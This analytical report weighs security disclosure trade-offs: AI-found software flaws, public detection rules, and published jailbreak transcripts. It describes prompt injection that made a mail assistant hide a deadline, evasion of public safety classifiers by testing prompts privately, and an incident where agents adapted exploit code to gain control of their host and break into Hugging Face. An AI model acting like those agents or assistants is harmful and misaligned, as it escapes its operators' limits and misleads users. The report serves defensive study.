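Glasswing therefore tests what happens when defenders disclose many more flaws than usual, mostly together with a fix. A typical catalogue entry describes the flaw and names the affected products, but doesn't include a working attack. Anthropic also held back some details. For example, its model built an exploit for wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Anthropic announced the flaw after it was patched and left the full technical analysis for later. Glasswing can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published the exploits, the tools or the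 model's attack traces.

### How much disclosure increased

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026. Mosk compared the 12 launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which couldn't join because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-owned companies from its models. The main estimate covers the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and comes from the equation

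log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + βGᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where

- Nᵢₜ is the number of flaws in firm i's products published in month t
- αᵢ allows for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's habit of publishing far more than a small router maker
- δₜ allows for anything that changed for every firm in the same month
- Gᵢₜ is 1 once a firm has joined Glasswing and 0 otherwise
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

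Mosk estimated β, the extra growth in disclosures at firms with access, at 0.784. This means disclosures grew about 119% more at those firms than at the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The table shows how the result changes with the comparison.

| Comparison | β | Extra growth in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 0.784 | 119% |
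| Chinese and Russian firms | 0.785 | 119% |
| Chinese firms, if Glasswing firms were already on a rising trend | 0.687 | 99% |
| Chinese firms, with access to an earlier Claude model counted separately | 0.486 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

The pretend launch had no effect, as expected if the method works. The Russian firms add almost no evidence because they contributed only ten flaws. The 63% figure is more informative. Chinese firms were also barred from Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February, so some of the doubling probably came from that model or other tools. The source of the doubling matters for judging Mythos Preview, but much less for judging how attackers respond to extra disclosures.

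The 40% figure is lower partly because the comparison stops before the biggest increases. Anthropic also gave access at launch to more than 40 organisations it didn't name. If some of the 26 comparison firms were among them, the estimate is too low.

The extra flaws don't seem to have been trivial or old. The number with the most serious possible effects rose about two and a half times. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, which would be unlikely if the firms were clearing out old reports.

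### A smaller share of a larger number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms' share. The chance that a flaw was already under attack when it was published fell by about 70%.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number they exploit stays the same, so neither result means that attacks fell. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 flaws one year and 2,000 the next, and attackers exploit 14 each year. The share halves from 1.4% to 0.7%. If disclosures grew by 119% instead, it would fall to 0.64%.

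The zero-day result is especially prone to this problem. People often discover a zero-day because they notice the attack, whereas usually nobody has attacked the flaws that a model finds by reading code. As Mosk points out, adding many such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should eventually fall as well as the share.

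Mosk therefore also estimated changes in the number of exploited flaws, this time using the 26 large non-Chinese firms as the comparison group because so few Chinese flaws had recorded attacks. The 95% ranges below are calculated from Mosk's standard errors.

| Flaws counted | Estimated change in number | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month of publication | +11% | −54% to +164% |
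| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Already exploited when published | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| First exploited in the three months after publication | −20% | −78% to +191% |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms. That is true of the three-month total, but the attacks that disclosure could have caused, shown in the last row, could have fallen by three quarters or almost tripled.

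Better statistics wouldn't have helped much, because there were so few exploited flaws to count. Before the launch, attackers first exploited about 0.46% of the firms' flaws in the three months after publication. In April and May, the firms published about 660 more flaws than they would have at their earlier pace. At that 0.46% rate, attackers would have exploited about three of the extra flaws, and three more cases in two months are easy to miss.

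The safest conclusion is that the additional flaws didn't lead to a large, quick rise in recorded attacks, even though attackers had plenty to work with. The number of the firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. A public scoring system that predicts attacks also rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, though its early scores depend heavily on how a flaw is described. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws, much like Allodi and colleagues' work-averse attackers.

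### Why the result may not apply elsewhere

Anthropic chose some of the largest American software makers, which have big security teams and products that often update themselves. A small company that suddenly published twice as many flaws might have more trouble fixing them, and its customers might take longer to install the patches. Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms became slower at fixing flaws reported through one large disclosure programme, but had no data on whether users installed the fixes.

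The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. The comparison would be distorted if China had tightened these rules around the time of the launch, but Mosk found no evidence that it did. After the launch, Chinese makers published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and the share published through independent organisations hardly changed. This check would miss any flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

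The slow detection of attacks on Chinese products is a bigger problem for the exploitation results. The first evidence of an attack appears a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms. In the main comparison, only eight Chinese flaws had recorded attacks within three months, so a few more could have changed the estimate noticeably. The fall in the share attacked within one month was statistically significant against the Chinese firms but not against the other large firms. Over three months, it was significant only against the other large firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

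Three months is also a short wait, since the first recorded attack often comes more than a year after publication. And attackers didn't have Mythos Preview during the study. If they get models that can cheaply turn many disclosures into exploits, the limit on their capacity may disappear.

### Counts of AI-found flaws

VulnCheck checked AI-found flaws against its own catalogue of exploited flaws. In July it reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%. One of the 14, in the website software Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without an account. It was among the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck had credited to Glasswing by that time.

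VulnCheck concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others, because their 1.3% rate is close to its overall figure of 1.4%. But the overall figure includes new attacks on old flaws, while most AI-found flaws are recent. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 1% of all flaws within three months of publication. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers might exploit them slightly less often than average or about twice as often.

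A later count looks more reassuring. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, of which attackers had exploited two. At a rate of 1%, they would have exploited four or five, so the difference could easily be luck. Some of the 442 had also been public for only a short time.

### The flaws that nobody has fixed yet

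These counts cover only published flaws, and most of the flaws Anthropic's models found are still secret. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of its findings in open-source software. The table shows the tally as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
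| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, taken from VulnCheck. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two figures and found that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows about. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

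The backlog contains some false alarms. The maintainer of curl, the file-transfer program, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19. Six were minor flaws, and nine were still awaiting a decision. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they counted flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers didn't intend to fix. Their figure is also weak evidence about the 3,225 reports they didn't review.

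Maintainers can also receive many reports of real flaws at once. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving one e-mail with 372 reports about radare2, a free program-analysis tool that one person maintains as a hobby. The reports included crash logs and steps to reproduce each flaw, and pancake found no false alarms among them. The project's policy is to fix and disclose every known flaw within 24 hours. Following it for all 372 would almost certainly have meant disclosing flaws before they were fixed.

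Unfixed flaws are the riskiest ones to publish, because most owners can do little without a patch. In the earlier example, publication raised the share of attackers who knew about a flaw from 10% to 60%. If that flaw had no patch, successful attacks would rise sixfold and stay at that level until the maintainer wrote a fix and people installed it. Publication could still make sense if attackers were already using the flaw, or if owners could switch off the affected feature.

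Anthropic follows the common practice of publishing flaws 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. VulnCheck complained in July that more than 150 findings had passed their deadline without being published. If those flaws had no patch, the delay probably protected users. But when deadlines aren't enforced, makers that could write a fix have less reason to do so.

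Curl, by contrast, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because private reports were taking too much time. Attackers can now read those reports before there is a fix. This trade-off is probably reasonable if the severity ratings are right. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Overrating severity in this way would more often keep a minor flaw private than expose a serious one.

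Maintainers could also ask AI to write the patches, but this may not clear the backlog safely. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from the first half of 2026 on six difficult flaws. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without breaking something else, and often blocked only some of the ways to attack it. Six hard cases can't show how well models patch ordinary flaws. But a partial fix is risky in open-source software because it shows attackers where to look while leaving another way in.

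Keeping the flaws secret works only until someone else finds them. Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, and VulnCheck thinks this shows that others are already finding the same flaws. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the label means that Anthropic found the same flaw twice, so the number doesn't show how often outsiders found it. Outsiders are, however, getting better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20% of the flaws in one standard test at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. Attackers can run such models on the same open-source code and may find some of the flaws before the maintainers fix them.

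## Do public detection rules help attackers avoid detection?

Public detection rules let attackers check privately whether an attack would raise an alert. Researchers have shown that this could work against many rules, but there is much less evidence that attackers do it. Public rules also reach organisations that couldn't write their own, so a rule that some attackers can get around may still do more good than one its author keeps secret.

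### How a rule matches an event

Computers record events such as a user logging in or a program starting. Large organisations usually collect these records in one place and check them against detection rules. Each record has named fields, such as the user's name or the command that started the program, and a rule is a set of conditions on those fields.

Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, describe a rule for Amazon's cloud service, where programs can log in with access keys. The rule raises an alert when Amazon's log records that one user created an access key for another. If Alice creates a key for herself, there is no alert. If she creates one for Bob, the rule raises an alert because someone may be misusing her account. The alert is false if she is an administrator setting up Bob's account.

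Detection rules are applied mechanically, so a copy of a rule gives the same result on an attacker's computer as on the victim's, and the attacker can rehearse in private. Without a copy, the attacker has to test on the victim's network, where each failure may prompt an investigation. In Swire's terms, publication raises the number of attempts an attacker can make without risking detection from almost none to as many as they like.

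Rehearsing an attack against public rules helps only as far as the attacker correctly guesses which rules the victim uses. An organisation may use different rules, change the public ones or add its own, and the attacker usually can't see which of these it has done.

Keeping detection rules secret doesn't always stop attackers from testing malware against them. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that attackers may get commercial security products and test malware against them. They can't read the rules in such a product, but they can see whether it raises an alert. Secrecy therefore probably protects a rule best when one organisation has written it for its own network and nobody can buy a copy.

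### Indicators and behaviour

Once an indicator such as an internet address is public, the attacker knows that defenders have it and can often replace it within minutes. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a graduate-student study of how hacking groups respond to exposure, left out addresses, domain names and file fingerprints because losing them disrupts a group too little.

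A behavioural rule describes something an attacker needs to do, such as creating an account with administrator rights. An attacker who has read the rule still needs to do it, so they have to find another method or a variation the rule doesn't cover. Either takes more work than registering a new address.

A published indicator therefore quickly loses most of its value against future attacks, although defenders can still use it to find old ones in stored logs. A published behaviour rule stays useful for longer, but attackers can read its exact wording, including any exceptions. If the maintainers of the access-key rule added an exception for one administrator, every reader would know which account the rule excludes. A company can keep such an exception in its own private copy.

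### How many rules can attackers evade?

The best measurement comes from Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*. They took all 292 rules in the public Sigma collection, as of February 2021, that dealt with programs starting on Windows. This was the most common type, at 41% of all Sigma rules. For each rule, they carried out the action it was meant to detect, then looked for a way to achieve exactly the same result without triggering that rule or any other Sigma rule that the original action hadn't triggered.

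| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evaded | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion looked possible, but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule already faulty | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

In most of the unconfirmed cases, the researchers couldn't obtain the malware, or settling the question would have taken too much work. The true share of evadable rules could therefore be well above 45%.

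This shows what a patient reader of the rules can do, but not that attackers read them. Uetz and colleagues point out that attackers can also evade a rule by accident, by doing something slightly differently from the example its author had in mind. The evidence also doesn't show that secret rules would hold up better. The researchers see evasion as a general problem with written rules, because no author can list every variation of an attack. A secret rule with the same wording would have the same gaps, though an attacker would have more trouble finding them. Measuring how much more would require giving the same task to two groups of testers and showing the rules to only one.

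The 38% is also a share of rules, while a break-in usually takes several steps and defenders need only one alert to start an investigation. If a break-in takes three steps, each covered by a different rule, and attackers can evade 38% of rules, they can get past all three in about 5% of cases, assuming the rules are independent. The real figure is probably higher because attackers can choose their steps and some steps have no rule.

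Uetz and colleagues also built a second detector to work alongside the rules. It uses machine learning to classify new events by whether they look more like the attacks described in the rules or the organisation's normal activity. They tested it on 512 evasions they had written and four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users. At its standard setting, the detector caught 70% of the evasions and raised no false alerts.

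The evasions were aimed at the rules, so the 70% might fall if attackers also targeted the detector. The researchers published the detector's code, but each organisation trains it on its own records. An attacker who downloads the code can't reproduce a particular company's version without that company's data. Defenders could therefore share the rules and the method and still run a detector that outsiders can't test their attacks against in advance.

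### Who corrects public rules?

Publication lets many people find mistakes in a rule. Uetz and colleagues submitted corrections for the faulty rules they found that nobody had yet fixed or removed, and the Sigma project fixed four of them as a result. Long and Evans studied the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and from a collection run by Splunk, a company whose software searches logs. In both collections, maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of the rules at least once. For half of the changed rules, the first change came within 61 days in Sigma and within 147 days in Splunk's collection.

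Long and Evans then used a language model to sort the changes by purpose. In Sigma, 41% of the changes made a rule catch more and 30% reduced false alarms. Nearly 30% of the Sigma rules went back and forth between the two aims. One Splunk rule for new administrator accounts switched repeatedly between a broad version and a narrow one, apparently because the maintainers never settled which was better. The model inferred the purposes only from the text of the rules and couldn't classify 17% of the Sigma changes.

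Maintainers typically made consecutive false-alarm corrections 32 days apart and consecutive extensions of coverage 125 days apart. We would expect this if most corrections start with complaints, because a false alarm annoys somebody immediately, while an attack that a rule misses produces no alert to complain about. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026), in *Credible Threat Detection?*, likewise found that Sigma's users prompt a lot of work on false alarms. They also found contributions from inexperienced people and, in what they describe as anecdotal evidence, some changes that seemed to make a rule easier to evade. Outside review is probably much better at reducing false alarms in public rules than at closing gaps that attackers could use.

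Correcting a public detection rule doesn't help people who keep using an old copy. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) covers 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public GitHub projects. Only about 94,400 of the rules were distinct, with an average of 89 copies each. Rules by ten authors accounted for 80% of all adoption. Most projects had copied their rules from elsewhere, so later corrections to the originals didn't reach them. Half of the projects hadn't changed in more than two years.

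The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another project was 4.2 years. New collections filled with old rules add to this delay, so defenders didn't necessarily wait four years for protection. The delay does suggest that many collections are archives. At least one company's own collection had no delay, and some products update automatically. SigmaHQ lists a free monitoring system, Security Onion, that updates its rules every day.

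Old copies of public rules create a risk similar to that of unpatched software. When maintainers extend a rule, anyone can compare the two versions and see what the old one missed, and organisations using the old copy still miss it. None of these studies looked for attackers who exploit this, but the risk is a good reason to publish rules through a channel that delivers corrections automatically.

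Public rules also vary a lot in quality. One of the shared YARA rules set off 1,337 false alarms on harmless files. Malware that makes the news gets public rules sooner. The WannaCry ransomware had one the day it became known, and the Sunburst backdoor had one within two days. The first public rule for QakBot, a less publicized program that often lets in other malware, took more than 12 years. The true delay was probably shorter, because the method relied on file names and programmers' notes and could have missed earlier rules. Commercial products may also have detected QakBot long before.

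### How attackers react to published warnings

If publication mainly helped attackers, we might see the effect in a public list of hacked websites. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton tested this in 2009 with websites that criminals had broken into and used for phishing, tricking people into typing their passwords into a fake page. Some of the addresses were on PhishTank, a public list, while others were shared only within closed groups of defenders. Defenders can use a public listing to clean up a site, but other criminals can also learn from it that somebody has already broken in.

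According to *Evil Searching*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, attackers broke into about 10% of the hacked machines again within four weeks and about 20% within six months. Publicly listed sites had slightly fewer repeat break-ins than unlisted sites. Moore and Clayton think this is because the list did more to get sites repaired than to attract new criminals.

Many criminals also found targets by using ordinary search engines to look for websites with known flaws. Where the logs showed such a search, nearly half of the sites suffered another break-in within six months. Attackers therefore learned little from the public list that they couldn't find out themselves. The two sets of sites may have differed in other ways, and the data are old, so the safest conclusion is that public listing did no visible harm. Listing a hacked site also differs from publishing a detection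 rule, because the site's owner can fix the weakness that the listing reveals.

Hacking groups sometimes change their tools after someone exposes them. In March 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published details of spying software known as StrongPity. *Whack a Mole* (2018), by the security company Cylance, reports that the operators registered new domains about two weeks later. They also changed file names and small parts of the code, and Cylance thought these changes took very little effort. But they still hid the software in many of the same free programs. The new version also left a new trace by tampering with Windows' built-in antivirus in an unusual way, which Cylance called a "dead giveaway" to anyone watching for it.

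A group known as APT12 did something similar in 2014. Infosecurity Magazine's *New York Times Hackers Retool for New Onslaught* reports that the group's malware began to communicate differently after a security company published an analysis of it. The group kept sending infected Word documents by e-mail. In both cases, the attackers changed the details that were easiest to detect and kept more of their general method.

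The largest disruption followed a February 2013 report by Mandiant that linked a group called APT1 to the Chinese military. APT1 changed the registration details of five domains the next day, and its activity took 153 days to return to normal. Even so, in March 2014 another company found the group using domains that had been public since as early as 2011. Attackers evidently don't always replace public indicators, even when they can.

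Students at Columbia SIPA compared eight hacking groups and concluded that public exposure usually disrupted a group temporarily but seldom stopped it. The two exceptions, APT1 and another Chinese group, gave up only after US prosecutors had also charged some of their members. The students chose groups that had received a lot of publicity and didn't compare them with groups that hadn't. Security companies are also more likely to write about a group that reacts to exposure than one that doesn't. These cases show that attackers can respond to publication within days or weeks, but they don't show how often attackers do so.

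Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) argue in *The CTI Echo Chamber* that understanding of how attackers and their victims change over the long term is patchy because structured data is lacking. Without such data, a group that goes quiet after a report may look defeated when it has only changed its tools.

### How long an indicator stays useful

An indicator can still stop attacks if defenders act on it before the attacker replaces it. *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly defenders act. The researchers sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security organisations. Each program contacted a unique web address whenever somebody ran it, so the researchers could follow it from one organisation to the next.

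Blocking services often blocked the address within 24 hours, while domain registrars took eight to 11 days to suspend it. About two thirds of the security organisations analysed the programs, but only 17% shared what they learned, and more than half of the indicators each one produced were not passed on. The timings are only a rough guide because they come from a small number of test addresses that no real attacker was using.

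Suppose an attacker takes two weeks to set up new addresses, as StrongPity's operators apparently did. An organisation that blocks the old addresses after one day gets 13 days of protection, and one that waits ten days for a suspension gets four. If the attacker took ten days or less, the second organisation would get no protection. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which indicators had often been in use for weeks before a public list included them. Speed of delivery therefore matters a lot for indicators, but secrecy seems to matter less, because an attacker may stop using an indicator within a month even if defenders keep it private.

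Galloway and colleagues also found the clearest evidence that attackers use public information about defences. Security companies run suspicious files on isolated computers called sandboxes, and a project on GitHub lists the internet addresses of many of them. Some malware checks the computer's address against the list and shuts down if it finds a match. The researchers searched 90 days of files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for three of these addresses and found 874 files containing all three. The two most common malware families in the sample used almost identical lists, and one family's developer credited the GitHub project. When the researchers simulated the list's effect on their own test programs, 25% fewer security organisations received the resulting information.

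The list isn't a detection rule, and a malware author can copy it without understanding much about it. Working around a rule usually requires testing and some thought. That may be why there is good evidence that attackers use the list but not that they rehearse against rules. Another possible explanation is that rehearsals happen on private machines, where researchers can't see them. Ransbotham's finding that attacks were more common on flaws with a public signature doesn't settle this, for the reasons given earlier. AI agents could make rehearsals much easier by running the tests themselves.

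### Rules and classifiers for AI systems

According to SigmaHQ, the Agent Threat Rules format covers prompt injection, leaks of the information an agent is working with, and "tool poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a tool the agent relies on. The rules can be converted to Sigma's format, so a company could run them on its existing logging system.

The difference between indicators and behaviour also applies here. In the hijacking contest's mail scenario, a rule that matches the exact words of the fake advertisement is much like an indicator, since an attacker can evade it by changing the words. A rule that detects the assistant hiding an unrelated message targets the attack's purpose, so publishing it will probably help attackers less. However, it will also raise false alarms when users want a message hidden.

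The 38% figure can't be applied to such rules, because Uetz and colleagues studied commands that start programs on Windows, and those commands have to follow a fairly strict form. Ordinary language offers far more ways to ask for the same thing, so attackers can probably evade a larger share of rules that match the text of prompts. Rules that match an agent's actions are closer to the ones in the study, because an agent usually acts through a limited set of tools.

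Instead of written rules, many developers use a safety classifier, which is a model that judges whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Some companies let anyone download one, as Meta does with its Llama Guard models. A small company can then protect its chatbot without training its own classifier, and can check the downloaded one for false alarms before using it. An attacker can download the same classifier and test prompts in private. If the classifier gives a score, the attacker can see whether each new version of a prompt is closer to avoiding detection.

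Contestants in the hijacking contest needed about 31 attempts for each success. They attacked whole AI systems rather than classifiers, but the number is a rough guide to how many failed attempts attackers could hide from an operator by testing privately.

An attacker can run a public classifier on their own computer and use only the prompts that pass. Tests of Grover's fake-news detector did much the same with articles, and the detector struggled with those that had already passed through it. Retraining the detector helped, but only users who install the new version benefit, as with copied YARA rules.

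A company could reduce the risk by training its copy on its own data, as Uetz and colleagues did with their second detector, or by adding private checks behind the public classifier. An attacker who had practiced only against the public version would know how to pass the first check but not the others. Neither measure is certain to work, because a prompt that gets past one classifier may well get past a similar one.

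### Publishing the rule or only the behaviour

An organisation could publish a description of the behaviour a rule detects, instead of the rule itself, and leave other defenders to write their own rules. An attacker would learn what defenders are looking for but would have no exact rule to test against. Organisations would also write different rules, so an attack that got past one organisation's rule might be caught by another's.

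The drawback is that many organisations would write no rules. Virkud and colleagues point out that companies without security staff rely on outside services, which draw partly on public rules. Organisations that did write their own rules would make their own mistakes, without thousands of other users to report false alarms. Even the reviewed Sigma collection had 12 faulty rules out of 292.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 organisations would install a public rule, but only 200 would write their own from a description. Suppose also that every attacker tests against public rules and can evade 38% of them, while the privately written rules always work. The public rule would protect 496 organisations on average, while the description would protect 200. Publishing the description would be better only if attackers could evade more than 75% of public rules. The adoption numbers are invented, but the other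 assumptions favour publishing the description.

The result changes if the defenders are few and capable. If ten AI companies would install a public rule, and eight of them would write their own from a description, publishing the description is better when attackers can evade more than 20% of public rules. That seems quite likely for rules about the wording of prompts.

Rules that detect what an agent does are therefore usually worth publishing in full, especially when many small companies run the agent and receive updates automatically. The case for publishing is weaker for rules that match the wording of prompts. When a few large providers can fix the problem, a public description of the behaviour may be enough, and the providers can keep the exact filter private.

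## What do published attack transcripts give each side?

A transcript contains several kinds of information, and some are much more useful to attackers than others. In the mail scenario from the hijacking contest, an assistant obeyed a fake advertisement and left a contract deadline out of its summary. The finding is that a planted message can make this assistant hide other mail. The technique is to disguise an instruction as part of something harmless. The transcript also contains the exact words of the advertisement and may include the model's reasoning, the text many models write before they act. If the testers had used a real inbox, it might also contain secrets, such as a password that still works.

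| Layer | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A reason to check their own systems | A hint about where to look | Until someone fixes the weakness |
| Technique | Filters and tests that cover variations | A starting point for new attacks | Often longer than any one model is in use |
| Exact prompts or commands | Test cases, and text to search for in old logs | An attack they can copy | Until the target is fixed or blocks them |
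| Model's reasoning | An explanation of why the model acted | Hints about what persuades it | Until the developer retrains the model |
| Live secrets | Almost nothing that a private warning wouldn't give | Immediate access | Until the owner cancels them |

These are rough judgements, and attackers' gains usually last much longer with downloaded models than with hosted ones, which the provider can fix centrally.

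### How much a filter learns from one example

The best evidence that attack transcripts help defenders comes from an experiment that used very little attack text. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues gave a defender one example of each of several jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote many variations on each example ("proliferation"), and the defender trained a filter on them. The researchers then tested the filter on new prompts that used either the same strategies or altered versions of them.

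The filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the familiar strategies and more than 15 for the altered ones, but it also refused harmless requests slightly more often. If 2,400 of 10,000 attempts had worked before, fewer than 10 would work afterwards with a familiar strategy and fewer than 160 with an altered one.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 160 successes in 10,000 attempts, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 43 attempts, if the attempts are independent. At 10 in 10,000, the same chance takes nearly 700 attempts, which gives a provider much more time to notice the attacker and close the account.

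The models in that experiment are now very old, but later filters also learn from new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects prompts unlike those it was trained on and learns from them. The filter reached its best performance against a new wave of attacks after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, Meta's public filter, though the slowest wave took 38.

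*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 95.8% for a filter that also adapts to new attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. If both shares are 95.8% in a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the filter misses 42 attacks and raises 42 false alarms. If only one in 1,000 real prompts is an attack, the same filter would catch 958 attacks per million prompts and raise about 42,000 false alarms. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that it is practical for a company to block everything the filter flags.

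*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of updates to a filter in a working product. A round starts when the system confirms that the filter has failed on live traffic, either because a jailbreak took a new form or because the filter didn't cover some category of harmful request. The experiments cover three failures of each kind.

A company with that much traffic can collect fresh attacks itself, so it has less to gain from published transcripts than a company that has just launched its first chatbot. The newer company could also benefit indirectly if researchers sent their examples privately to the firms that make filters. And if one example per strategy improves a filter this much, a public library of thousands of similar prompts probably adds little for defenders who can generate their own variations.

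### What attackers get from the same example

Attackers can generate variations too, just as Peng and colleagues' defender does. In November 2025 Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that AI red teams endanger their clients by posting the prompts they use. Cox's main argument is that prompt injection has no complete fix, so blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly infinite number of variations, and an attacker can keep changing one published prompt until it works (quoted in Miessler, 2025, *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*).

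Miessler, who works in AI security testing, replied that a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is still worth having, and that defenders need to know how attacks work to build one. Serious attackers already know how to automate the search for variations. Miessler also said that careful testers share techniques or categories but withhold the exact prompts that worked against a customer.

The evidence for Miessler's broader claim, that openness about attacks helps defenders more than attackers, is weak. It comes from a review by Miessler's own AI system, which used more than 64 agents to analyse the arguments on both sides, and Miessler calls the results mixed. Miessler's point about serious attackers is more convincing, and it fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that the most capable attackers gain least from publication. But if anyone can generate these prompts on demand, defenders don't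 need the published ones much either. Publishing exact prompts most helps people who can paste them but can't set up a system to generate them.

Attackers have had many public prompts to copy. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had circulated in online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective succeeded in 95% of tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for over 100 days.

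Those figures show that developers in 2023 were slow to stop prompts they could easily have found. They can't be used to estimate how long a jailbreak lasts in 2026, because filters now learn much faster. Chang and colleagues write that new variants appear almost daily, which would be less likely if the old ones still worked everywhere. But studies of filters tend to count updates rather than days, so it is hard to say how long a published prompt keeps working against a current hosted model.

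It is also hard to measure how often attackers reuse published prompts. A jailbreak in live traffic may match a published one because the user copied it, because both came from the same forum, or because two people had the same idea. A study would need to count matching prompts before and after publication, much like the honeypot studies of software flaws. Providers have the necessary logs, which are mostly unavailable to outsiders.

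There is better evidence that attacks transfer between models, as many did in the hijacking contest. A provider that has fixed its own model may therefore think a transcript is safe to publish even though the attack still works on a competitor's model.

### Attack material as training data

Published attacks may also end up in the training data of AI models. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who heads the company's simulated attacks, argues that defenders used to have time to catch up after hackers shared a technique, because less experienced attackers had to read carefully, build a test system and correct many mistakes before using it. He says a model trained on the same blog posts and code can now do much of that work for the attacker.

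Fussell doesn't want public sharing to end, but thinks researchers should consider their audience before they publish. He expects the most advanced work to move to invitation-only groups. He admits that this will make it harder for newcomers to learn, and that security companies will lose public research they use to write detection rules, but he sees a benefit in important techniques staying effective for longer. That benefits IBM, which sells simulated attacks, but it is less clearly good for defenders, since a technique stays effective when most of them haven't learned to stop it.

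A developer could try to keep such material out of a model's training data. As a hypothetical example, suppose that removing all writing about cyberattacks cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model would fail twice as many tasks but still succeed on four out of five.

One published transcript would be a tiny part of a future model's training data, so it would probably change the model's abilities very little. Even with filtering, some attack material may remain, and a model can learn a good deal about attacks from ordinary writing about programming.

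Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from looking up material it wasn't trained on. During the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents retrieved published exploit code for a recent Linux flaw, adapted it and used it to gain more control over the machine they were running on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it on the material its developer left out.

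Fussell is therefore probably right that AI makes published techniques easier to use. But for any particular transcript, the main risk seems to be that an attacker gives it to a model directly. Publishers can reduce that risk by leaving out the exact commands, at least until owners have fixed the weakness.

### The records of the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the companies and outside investigators released different layers of the record.

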